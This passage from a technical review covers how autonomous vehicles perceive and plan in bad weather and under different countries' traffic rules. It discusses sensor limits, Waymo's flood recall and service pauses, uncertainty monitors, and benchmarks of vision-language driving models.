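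Part of this loss happens inside the sensor. A LiDAR receives a continuous signal along each ray, but a typical device keeps only the two or three strongest peaks and turns them into points. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded the whole signal. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from the sensor, used a machine to release fog in between, and worked out from fog-free recordings where each object's return should be. In the hardest conditions, where vehicles returned less than 40% of their clear-air signal, the object's return was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of rays. On the remaining rays, a detector that reads ordinary point clouds has no data from the object, and better training cannot supply it. The raw signal may still contain a weak return on some of those rays, which a LiDAR that kept more of the signal could recover.

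Radar is much less sensitive to fog because its wavelength is far larger than the droplets. Fog droplets have radii up to about 15 micrometres, according to *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025), while a 77 GHz car radar has a wavelength of nearly 4 millimetres. Raindrops are closer to that wavelength in size. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) cites earlier research showing that radar generally copes with rain better than cameras or LiDAR, but still suffers from scattering, clutter and signal loss. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) recommends using radar to compensate for cameras and LiDAR in fog and smoke. Radar cannot replace them, because it cannot read signs or detect painted lines.

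Yang and Bos trained five LiDAR detectors on KITTI's clear-weather scans and tested them on recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where snowflakes made up as much as 28% of the laser points. Filtering out the flakes improved average precision by 6.72% on average, so falling snow interferes with detection. Yet all five detectors scored higher as the snowfall grew heavier, with or without the filter. Cars in heavier snow returned more laser points, and the number of points was among the best predictors of whether a detector found a car.

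Yang and Bos attribute the extra points to settled snow. It makes a car slightly bigger and gives it a matt surface that scatters some of the laser light back to the sensor, whereas shiny paint can deflect the beam away. Their separate measurements of clean and snow-covered vehicles found both effects. Yang and Bos leave open whether pedestrians also become easier to detect. Earlier research had reported losses of up to 50% in heavy snow, but it pooled datasets from different LiDARs, so some of that loss may come from differences between the sensors.

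Reflections can also make a system detect obstacles that do not exist. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) tested this with a robot that builds a map of obstacles from a depth camera. Under severe glare, the robot's false-obstacle rate rose from 0.9% to 43.2%, its emergency stops rose from 0.12 to 6.84 per ten metres, and its success rate fell from 100% to 28.6%. Giving less weight to unreliable measurements raised the success rate to 91.4%. A closely related paper, *Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), used polished floors, glass walls and glossy tiles. Roads have fewer of these surfaces, and cars use other sensors, so the figures are better evidence of how glare causes false obstacles than of how often it does so in traffic.

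Cameras, LiDAR and radar do not measure how deep standing water is. A camera may detect the water by its reflections, and LiDAR by a gap in the returns from the road, but radar does not penetrate the water to reach the road either. Training on more pictures of floods can teach a model to recognise water, but depth has to come from another source, such as a map of low-lying streets.

### What training on bad weather recovers

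To study how a model handles scenes that look unlike those it has learned, researchers need images of the same place in different weather. In an early approach, one team added artificial fog to clear images from Cityscapes. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) recounts that the same team later produced ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences. ACDC has 4,006 real street images, split evenly between night, fog, rain and snow. Each comes with an image of the same scene in normal conditions, so researchers can check whether a model that detects the kerb by day misses it at night.

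Developers still use ACDC to test adaptation. *ICM* (2026), for example, starts from 2,975 labelled clear-weather images in Cityscapes and adapts to ACDC's 1,600 training images without using their labels. SHIFT, a simulated dataset from 2022, added sequences in which rain gradually thickens or daylight fades, so researchers can look for the point at which a model begins to fail.

Training on real bad-weather data can greatly improve detection. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), a LiDAR detector trained on KITTI scored 6.8 for cars in Canadian snow. Adding snowy Canadian scans to its training raised the score to 32.6, and a detector trained on the Canadian data alone reached 47.9. But the Canadian data also has larger cars and comes from a LiDAR with half as many beams as KITTI's, so training on it adapts the detector to more than snow. Eskandar found that adding rainy scans to a large clear-weather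 training set brought no improvement, which is another reason not to credit the weather alone.

### A pedestrian hidden by glare

Most robustness tests degrade the whole image, so they cannot separate the effect of a general loss of quality from the effect of losing the one object that matters. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) separated these effects using 691 scenes from Boston and Singapore in which another road user was on the car's path, at a median distance of 18.8 metres. They added artificial glare or lens dirt either over that road user or at the same height on the far side of the image.

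They gave the images to three vision-language-action models, AutoVLA, Impromptu-VLA and Qwen-Drive. Glare or dirt away from the road user left the models' plans unchanged. When it covered the road user, AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA kept their speed or accelerated, and AutoVLA's plans led to more collisions. Qwen-Drive slowed down, although fog over the whole image raised its collision rate. Safety barely changed when only the latest frame was degraded.

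Training cannot restore the hidden pedestrian to the image, but it could teach a planner to slow down when part of its path is obscured. Qwen-Drive's response to glare and dirt suggests this is possible. However, the experiment compares a single plan with the recorded movements of other road users, so it does not show whether a car would have corrected itself a second later.

### Floods and a recall

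On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove on. The fault was in how the system responded after detecting the water. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

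As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The final remedy was still under development, according to the regulator's letter of 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

Later that month, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). The April restrictions concerned higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied to that street. Waymo paused service in Atlanta and Texas, five cities in all, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

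Waymo has also paused its San Francisco service several times. It told KTVU that it paused on 25 December 2025 after a flash flood warning (*Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped service during a storm on 18 November 2026. Five days later, Waymo stopped before the next storm arrived, citing forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

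People make these decisions for a whole fleet, using forecasts, but a car that meets a flooded lane or a bank of fog needs a monitor that responds within seconds.

### Confidence scores and calibration

Most detectors already produce a confidence score, and the simplest monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the detections with 90% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort $n$ detections into bins $B_m$ by confidence, then compare the accuracy of each bin with its average confidence:

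$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A detector that is perfectly calibrated in clear weather may become overconfident in fog. If it makes 500 detections at 90% confidence, of which 70% are correct, and 500 at 60% confidence, of which 50% are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to 0.15. The monitor then accepts many detections that it should flag.

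A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every class score by a constant $T$ before applying the softmax function. With $T=2$, the classifier that labelled the auto-rickshaw a car with 64% probability would give that label 46%. Engineers choose $T$ using labelled examples, so a value chosen on clear-weather examples can still leave a detector overconfident in fog.

Calibration also covers only the detections that a network makes. A pedestrian whom the detector misses has no box or score, so the calculation leaves them out. Comparing successive frames can catch some of these misses. In simulator tests with a low sun ahead, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that detection of a stop sign became inconsistent at the distances where the car needed to detect it. The experimenters had also altered the sign's appearance, so glare was not the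 only cause. A monitor that compares frames could flag a sign that appears and disappears, but not one that the detector misses in every frame.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately for the same task. On familiar data the networks tend to agree, while on unfamiliar data their differences in training can lead them to different answers. If network $k$ of $K$ gives the class probabilities $p^{(k)}$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all the networks, a standard measure of disagreement is

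$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\bigl(p^{(k)}\bigr), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j .$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. Suppose four networks estimate the probability that a dim shape is a pedestrian. If two give 95% and two give 5%, the disagreement is 0.71 bits, which suggests that the networks have not reliably learned this appearance. If all four give 50%, the disagreement is zero, but each network is uncertain, as it should be when the information is missing. A monitor needs to track both the disagreement between networks and the uncertainty of each one.

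Neither quantity reveals an error that all the networks share. If all four give a 5% chance of a pedestrian and a pedestrian is there, the disagreement is zero and each network's own uncertainty is low. Networks trained on the same recordings are likely to share such errors. Guo and Song did not test an ensemble, but their three planners illustrate the problem. When the road user was hidden, a monitor comparing AutoVLA with Impromptu-VLA would often have found that both planned to continue at speed. Adding Qwen-Drive would have exposed a disagreement, because it tended to slow down.

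Ensembles also need a lot of computation. Four full networks need about four times as much as one, and the car must produce a new plan several times a second.

### Distance from familiar data

Another method ignores the network's answer and asks how unusual its input is. Inside a network, each image becomes a list of numbers $f(x)$, called features. Engineers compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features over the training data, then measure how far a new image lies from them:

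$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the training average, accounting for features that usually rise and fall together. A system might use only two features, the brightness of the road and of the sky, with a correlation of 0.9 in training. A road and sky that are both two standard deviations brighter than average have a distance of 2.1. A road that bright under a sky two standard deviations darker than average has a distance of 8.9, because that combination is so rare. Headlights shining on a flooded street at night could produce it.

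If engineers set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary frames pass, a camera running at ten frames per second triggers a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring several unusual frames in a row reduces false alarms, but the car then drives further before it responds.

The method fails when the features leave out what makes a scene dangerous. A network trained to tell cars from lorries may not learn features that distinguish a wet road from a flooded one. The flooded road may then be only a small distance from the training data, and the system will drive on without a warning. An unusual roadside advertisement may also trigger a false alarm.

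Guo and Song compare each frame with a recent clean one instead of with the training data. Their method divides the image into small blocks and measures the texture in each, $E_F$ in the new frame and $E_R$ in the clean one. It flags a block as degraded when

$$E_F < 0.35\,E_R \quad\text{and}\quad E_R > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ excludes the 30% of blocks that had the least texture to begin with. It also flags blocks that have suddenly turned white. The method flagged 67% of the frame under fog and 33% under lens dirt. It depends on having a clean frame to compare, so it fails if the fog was there from the start of the drive. It may also miss dirt over smooth asphalt, which has little texture to lose.

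A system can also check one sensor against another. The survey of radar in adverse conditions describes one that compares radar and LiDAR points to detect when the LiDAR has degraded, and then relies on radar points from stationary objects. This check does not need a clean earlier frame, but it misses conditions that affect both sensors.

### Rules for the operational design domain

A rule-based monitor compares measured conditions with the limits in the operational design domain. It might permit driving only while

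$$\text{speed}\le v_{\max},\quad \text{rain}\le r_{\max},\quad \text{visibility}\ge s_{\min},\quad \text{position}\in\text{map}$$

all hold. Engineers can read, test and change each limit, which is harder with a distance in feature space. Waymo's interim flood remedy worked through limits of this kind, and the company could apply it to every affected car on the day of the incident.

The weakness of a rule that limits driving by weather is that the quantity it uses may not reflect how well the car can drive. Yang and Bos tested several explanations for why detectors missed cars in snow. The number of LiDAR points on a car mattered most in both of their datasets, while snowfall intensity had almost no predictive value. A limit on snowfall would therefore have stopped some cars that could still detect other vehicles and allowed some that could not to continue. A rule based on how many LiDAR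 points the car receives from objects at a given distance would address the detection problem more directly.

A rule also cannot cover a condition that nobody wrote down, such as the unfamiliar stop sign in the Tokyo example.

### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the gentlest response is to slow down. A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see, which means

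$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le s,$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t_r$ its reaction time, $a$ its braking rate and $s$ its range of detection. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car at 64 km/h (40 mph) needs 49 metres. If fog cuts the range to 25 metres, the highest safe speed is 44 km/h. Slower driving delays passengers and may put the car at risk from faster traffic behind. It also does not make every hazard passable, as the flood recall showed.

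Guo and Song tested a system that repairs degraded images so that the car can keep driving. It fills a small degraded area from the last clean frame, and replaces the whole image if more than a quarter of it is lost. This reduced collisions in the conditions that had made each planner worse, without significantly increasing them on clean images. But when the degradation persists, the replacement comes from two seconds earlier, so it doesn't show a pedestrian who has stepped onto the road since then. Some systems can also adapt their models while driving, but this may be too slow for a car in front of a flooded lane, which has to act at once.

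Stopping avoids the danger of driving on but may create other dangers. During the storm of 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street in San Francisco, blocking one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A passenger elsewhere in the city reported that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half, and that he could no longer reach customer support. Each stop may have been sensible, but together they kept him on flooded streets for longer.

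The car can also request help from a remote operator, which works well for one car but badly when hundreds request it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic signals out across the city. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Some cars also requested confirmation from staff that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service and directed cars to pull over and park.

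Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour for an answer.

Remote help also depends on a connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and warned that cars cut off from remote staff could obstruct the response to an earthquake or fire. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then need to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

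Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but more cars will cross without a human check.

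## Traffic rules and customs that change the right decision

When the power failed in San Francisco, Waymo's cars treated each dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as Californian law requires. British drivers treat a junction with dark signals as unmarked, so nobody has priority. A car may therefore need to act differently in the two places, even if it correctly detects the dark signal and every vehicle around it in both.

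### One junction under six sets of rules

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) compiles traffic handbooks for six countries, mostly from Wikipedia and earlier research. The table gives some of their entries. A "short turn" stays on the near side of the road, so it is a right turn where traffic drives on the right and a left turn where it drives on the left.

| | Side of the road | Short turn on a red light | Stop sign | School warning sign |
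|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Right | Usually allowed after a full stop | Red octagon | Yellow-green pentagon |
| China | Right | Generally allowed, giving way to others | Red octagon | Yellow triangle |
| Japan | Left | Only on a green arrow | Red inverted triangle | Yellow diamond |
| United Kingdom | Left | Only on a green arrow | Red octagon | Red-bordered triangle |
| Singapore | Left | Only where a sign or arrow permits it | Red octagon | Red-bordered triangle |
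| India | Left | Entries conflict | Red octagon | Red-bordered triangle |

The material conflicts on whether India allows the turn unless a sign forbids it or only where a sign permits it, so a developer would have to check the official code.

Rules on red lights are difficult for a driving system because the absence of a sign also has a meaning. At a junction with no sign about turning on red, drivers may usually turn in the United States but must wait in Singapore. In Tokyo, where traffic drives on the left, a car that turned right on red as it would in the United States would cross the path of other traffic.

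Some of these rules differ between cities in the same country. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that San Francisco allows a right turn on red, while New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it.

Rules that appear on signs vary less between countries than the signs themselves. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) compares 34 Russian signs that impose a definite rule with signs and markings in six other countries. The share with an equivalent ranged from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey, and was 91% in China. For many signs, a developer can therefore keep the rule and train the system to recognize a new image. The comparison leaves out warning signs and the default rules that apply where there is no sign.

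### Customs that no sign shows

In all six countries that Ma and colleagues cover, the law gives pedestrians priority at a crossing without signals, but their notes describe quite different driver behavior. Japanese drivers are expected to slow down early and stop completely. In China, compliance is mixed, and electric bicycles often cross late. In India, the law requires drivers to yield, but in practice they slow down and assert themselves among the other traffic. Drivers entering Indian roundabouts must also yield to circulating traffic, but so few do that the authorities have put signals on many large roundabouts.

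Drivers also negotiate through small signals, such as edging forward or flashing their headlights. A flash may mean "go first" in one place and "stay back" in another. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research, blogs and expert opinion, and found that such cues vary between countries and between regions of one country. Most earlier comparisons had covered fewer than ten countries. The evidence on customs is therefore much more limited than the evidence on rules, and drivers' handbooks cannot fill the gap.

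Where custom conflicts with the law, the developer also has to choose which one the car follows. A car that waits for Indian drivers to yield at a roundabout may wait a long time and hold up the traffic behind it. If it pushes in as they do, it breaks the law. Either way, the car has to predict that other drivers will follow the custom.

### Why recordings from one country are not enough

Let $s$ be the layout and traffic at a junction, $c$ the country, and $y=f(s,c)$ the correct action. In American recordings, $c$ never changes. Two policies then fit the data equally well:

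- after a full stop at a red light, turn right if the way is clear;
- do the same, but only in the United States.

They give the same action in every American recording, so their training error is the same, and training does not favor the second, which is more complicated. This is the concept shift described earlier, which more American recordings cannot fix.

Adding Japanese recordings helps only if the input also contains something that differs between the countries. If half the recordings come from each country and the network receives only $s$, drivers turn in half of its examples of a clear red light and wait in the other half. The best it can learn is a 50% probability of turning, which is wrong in both countries.

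Real images usually also contain clues to the country, often the number plate of the car ahead at a red light. According to the handbooks, ordinary private cars in Japan have white plates with green characters, including a place name in Japanese script. Most private cars in China have blue plates with white characters, and British cars have yellow plates at the rear. The network can use such clues, written $k$, to learn a function of $(s,k)$ that outputs "turn" when the plates are American and "wait" when they are Japanese.

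A commercial car can also use satellite positioning to determine which country it is in, which is more dependable than reading license plates. It still needs that country's rules and a way to apply them.

### A test without country labels

Ma and colleagues built GeoDrive-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models (VLMs) can do this from images alone. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes in the six countries, and the model is not told which country a scene is from. Perception questions cover what is in the scene, including the meaning of signs. Prediction questions cover what other road users will do, and planning questions cover what the car should do. Region questions cover local rules, such as the usual design of a school warning sign, and the answer may not be visible in the image.

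The wrong options are often correct somewhere else. To make sure that the answer really depended on the country, the researchers kept the image and question fixed and gave a checking model the corresponding rule from each of the other five countries in turn. If $a(x,q,r_c)$ is the answer to question $q$ about image $x$ under the rule of country $c$, they kept the question only if

$$a(x,q,r_{c'})\neq a(x,q,r_c)\quad\text{for at least one other country } c'.$$

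This filter and basic quality checks cut about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,873. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose judgments had matched those of human experts on 91% of a sample, then audited the remaining questions, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Some wrong answers probably remain. The filter is also fairly lenient because a question passes if even one country differs, so a model that always applies the most common rule can still answer many of the questions correctly.

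The study tested seven open models with three prompts. The first asked for an answer straight away. The second asked the model to identify the country, state its rule, describe the scene and then answer. The third supplied the relevant rule and asked the model to apply it step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | US perception, direct | Japan perception, direct | Japan perception, rule supplied | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | All questions, rule supplied |
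|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64.5 | 2.0 | 47.1 | 42.2 | 43.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 81.7 | 22.4 | 79.0 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0 | 16.4 | 82.4 | 57.9 | 51.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.4 | 15.6 | 94.5 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 77.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 71.1 | 46.9 | 91.3 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 72.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 91.9 | 31.9 | 94.5 | 59.9 | 54.6 | 76.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.4 | 17.6 | 95.8 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 77.2 |

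Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 97.0% on American perception questions but 16.4% on Japanese ones, which is below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. A model that could not make out the images would score near chance, so this one must be repeatedly choosing particular wrong answers, as it would if it applied another country's rule. Road signs dominate the Japanese questions, and Ma and colleagues give the example of the triangular stop sign, where the models often detect the triangle but do not connect it with stopping. The car in the Tokyo example could have failed in the same way.

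The weaker performance on Japan does not extend to planning questions, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77.5% for Japan and 67.0% for the United States. Slowing down or yielding is often the right plan, and a model can choose it without knowing the local rule.

The researchers sorted by hand about 500 wrong answers from InternVL3-8B and a retrained version of it. Rule gaps, where the model applied the wrong rule to a scene it had otherwise understood, made up 84% of the original model's errors on Japanese questions and 77% on Indian ones. Mistaking the country can account for at most 16% of the Japanese errors, so telling the model where it is would probably not have helped much. The researchers did not test this by giving a model the country's name without the rule. That would have been the most useful comparison for a car with satellite positioning.

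### What supplying the rule does

Supplying the rule raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Japanese perception from 16.4% to 82.4%. The model could evidently see enough of the image but lacked the rule. However, the supplied text was the exact clause needed to answer the question, and it sometimes nearly stated the answer. Further tests on three of the models show how much this mattered. The figures for the wrong rule and the full handbook are averages of the published scores for the four question types, weighted by the number of questions of each type.

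| Condition | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, no rule | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| Image, right rule | 78% | 77% | 72% |
| Image, wrong rule | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Image, full handbook | 61% | 77% | 73% |
| No image, no rule | 47% | 49% | 46% |
| No image, right rule | 65% | 65% | 66% |

All three models did better with the rule and no image than with the image and no rule. Almost half of their answers were correct even with neither the rule nor the image, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Many questions therefore give away part of the answer in their wording, or can be answered correctly by choosing a cautious option. Blurring the images enough to obscure the lettering on signs lowered these models' scores by only two or three points when they answered directly.

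The wrong rule came from another section of the same country's handbook. With it, the models scored slightly lower than they did with no rule. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models do not check whether a rule fits the scene. The test does not cover a mistake a car might make near a border, which is to use the right section of the wrong country's code.

When given the full handbook, the model has to find the relevant clause itself. Ma and colleagues report that this noticeably weakened the original models, but in their results the drop is clear only for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose planning score fell from 83.3% with the right clause to 51.5% with the full handbook. The other two models did about as well either way.

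### When written reasoning makes the answer worse

Asking the models to reason without giving them a rule lowered the scores of five of the seven. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 58.8% to 50.5%, and on British planning questions it fell from 63.1% to 35.8%. The two weakest models improved by one or two points.

One of InternVL3-8B's answers suggests how this happens. The model had to identify the standard number plates for private cars in the country shown, which was China. It wrote that Chinese private cars have white plates with black characters, then described the blue plates in the image as white. Its final choice, black plates with white characters, contradicted both statements. Each step of a written answer becomes input for the next, so a false rule near the start can distort everything after it, including the description of the image.

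In another example, InternVL3-8B recognised Japan, the United Kingdom, India and China from details such as Japanese text and auto-rickshaws. It then gave a yellow diamond as the school warning sign for all four, which is correct only for Japan.

Ma and colleagues argue that reasoning strengthens a model's mistaken assumptions about a region when it has no correct rule to work from. The examples fit this explanation, but unfamiliar countries cannot be the whole cause, because Qwen3-VL-8B's score on American region questions also fell, from 56.2% to 34.8%. The researchers capped answers at 512 tokens (word fragments), so some long answers may have been cut off.

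Reasoning can help when the information it needs is in the image. *Reasoning to Regulate* (Luo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave VLMs the ability to reason step by step about which lanes a traffic sign governs, and accuracy improved significantly. The sign and the lanes are both visible, whereas a default rule on red lights has to come from memory or a handbook.

An explanation that cites a local rule can mislead a passenger, because it sounds well informed whether or not it affects how the car drives.

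### Looking up the local handbook

Li and colleagues had proposed supplying the rule two years earlier, in a system called LLaDA. It takes the driver's plan, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected and the local driver's handbook, all as text. GPT-4 first picks one or two keywords, such as "right turn". The system finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 then rewrites the plan to fit those paragraphs. For a plan to turn right on red in New York City, LLaDA returned the advice not to do so without a sign permitting it.

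LLaDA's advice was not always as good. When an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a German motorway, it told the driver to move right. This is wrong for drivers in the leftmost lane, who have to move left to open a corridor between the lanes. In a survey, 24 people, three quarters of them from the United States, were shown the local law and rated eight of LLaDA's instructions. They judged that the instruction strictly followed the law in 70.3% of the ratings, and that it was very or extremely helpful in 82.8%.

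Li and colleagues also tested LLaDA with a planner called GPT-Driver, which they had trained on recordings from Singapore and moved to Boston, where traffic drives on the opposite side of the road. LLaDA's guidance reduced the average displacement error over three seconds from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. One centimetre is a very small gain for a system meant to correct such a large difference in rules. The choice of measure may partly explain this, since few three-second stretches of driving depend on a local rule.

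The timing of the lookup is also a problem. In the version for human drivers, LLaDA corrects a plan only when somebody asks, typically because another driver has honked or something looks odd. Nothing would prompt that question at a junction where the rule has changed but everything looks normal. An automated car would therefore have to consult the handbook at every decision, and in 2024 the language model was too slow for that.

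### Training the rules into a model

Ma and colleagues' DriveOPD avoids the lookup by teaching the handbook to the model in advance. It starts with two copies of one VLM. The teacher receives the image, the question and the country's handbook, in which the words "this country" replace every country name. The student receives only the image and the question. The student writes an answer, and at each token the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token. For an answer $y$, image $x$, question $q$ and handbook $h$, the loss is

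$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\text{KL}\bigl(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,q,h,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,q,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{r_j}.$$

Here $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer already written. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. For example, if only two answers are possible and the teacher gives "stop" 90%, the loss at that token is 1.15 when the student gives it 20% and 0.04 when the student gives it 80%. Training changes only the student, which can lower its loss by inferring from the image which rules the teacher was given.

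The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on direct answers from 57.9% to 75.7%, and InternVL3-8B's from 61.0% to 77.3%. Without being given the rule, each model now did at least as well as it had when given the rule before. In the InternVL3 version, rule gaps fell from 84% to 34% of the sampled Japanese errors. The Qwen version still scored seven points lower when asked to reason first, while the InternVL3 version scored almost the same.

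These gains are hard to interpret because the student was scored on the same 5,053 questions it trained on. The training never used the correct answers, but the teacher had the handbook and was often right. The results therefore do not show that the student would do as well on new questions, let alone in a seventh country. On Japanese perception questions, the Qwen version rose from 16.4% to 97.2%, but on Japanese region questions, which test a wider range of rules, it rose only from 26.7% to 28.1%. It seems to have learned how to answer one common type of question more than it learned Japan's traffic code.

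Each country's images also come from a single dataset with its own cameras, so the student could have learned to recognise the camera instead of the country. Testing it on Japanese images from a different camera would show which it learned.

GeoDrive-Bench also has limits as a guide to driving. The seven models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest VLMs, and Ma and colleagues left out closed commercial models because outsiders cannot retrain them. The models also chose among written options rather than driving a vehicle.

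### From right-hand to left-hand traffic

*ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to driving, in which they had to give an action and a short path. The dataset has 3,847 hours of dashboard video from 63 countries and regions, collected from YouTube and Bilibili. In one test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was trained only on countries that drive on the right and tested on countries that drive on the left. In another, it was trained only on data from China. All scores run from 0 to 100, with higher being better. The path score is a rescaled average displacement error.

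| Trained on | Tested on | Correct action | Path | Scene understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | All regions | 29.52 | 53.07 | 89.15 |
| Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic | 10.95 | 78.95 | 89.24 |
| China | Europe | 12.72 | 75.33 | 87.37 |
| China | Japan and South Korea | 12.80 | 75.37 | 86.04 |
| China | United States | 11.69 | 81.18 | 87.34 |
| China | Other countries | 12.73 | 84.67 | 85.44 |

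Moving from right-hand to left-hand traffic did not change scene understanding, but the share of correct actions fell by almost two thirds. The model trained in China did just as badly in the United States, where traffic also drives on the right, so the drop seems to accompany any move to a new country, not just a change in driving side.

Even that conclusion is shaky, because the path scores in the researchers' table went up abroad, although they write that paths also got worse there. The test clips differ from row to row, so those from abroad may have had easier paths. The action labels are also sensitive to small changes. An action combines a change of speed with a change of direction, and slowing by 0.15 metres per second squared, which a passenger would hardly notice, already counts as braking. Another model had estimated all the movements from ordinary video. With three options for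 speed and three for direction, uniform guessing would score about 11% if both parts had to match.

The same benchmark includes larger models that were not trained on its data. GPT-5 chose the correct action in 22.39% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in 22.80%, both less often than the 3-billion-parameter model trained on all regions. The benchmark does not break these results down by country, so it is unclear whether the largest current models apply Japan's rules as well as America's.

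### Planners that receive the scene without errors

Smirnova and colleagues tested planners in a simulator that gives them the road layout and the other vehicles directly, so perception errors cannot affect the result. In each test scene, the right decision depends on one traffic sign. In some scenes, the shortest route to the destination uses a road that the sign forbids. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

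Standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time. They had no explicit access to the rules, so the result is weak evidence of how hard the rules are to follow, but it does show that seeing the road accurately and avoiding collisions are not enough to pass. Adding signs to the input of one planner, PlanT-2, and training it on drives that obeyed them raised its pass rate from 5.9% to 72.3% on maps kept out of training. All the rules were Russian and all the maps came from Moscow. A developer would need new demonstrations for Tokyo wherever the Japanese rule differs, including at junctions where no sign marks the difference.

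## Driving in a city the system has not seen

Smirnova and colleagues tested PlanT-2 on maps they had kept out of its training. The standard benchmark for end-to-end driving does not hold out maps this way, so a model can earn part of its score on streets it was trained on. Measuring how much worse a model drives in a new city requires test streets that were not in its training data.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

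That benchmark, NAVSIMv1, uses recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A model receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulator then moves the car along the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score combines five measures:

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{w_1\,\text{TTC}+w_2\,\text{EP}+w_3\,\text{C}}{w_1+w_2+w_3}.$$

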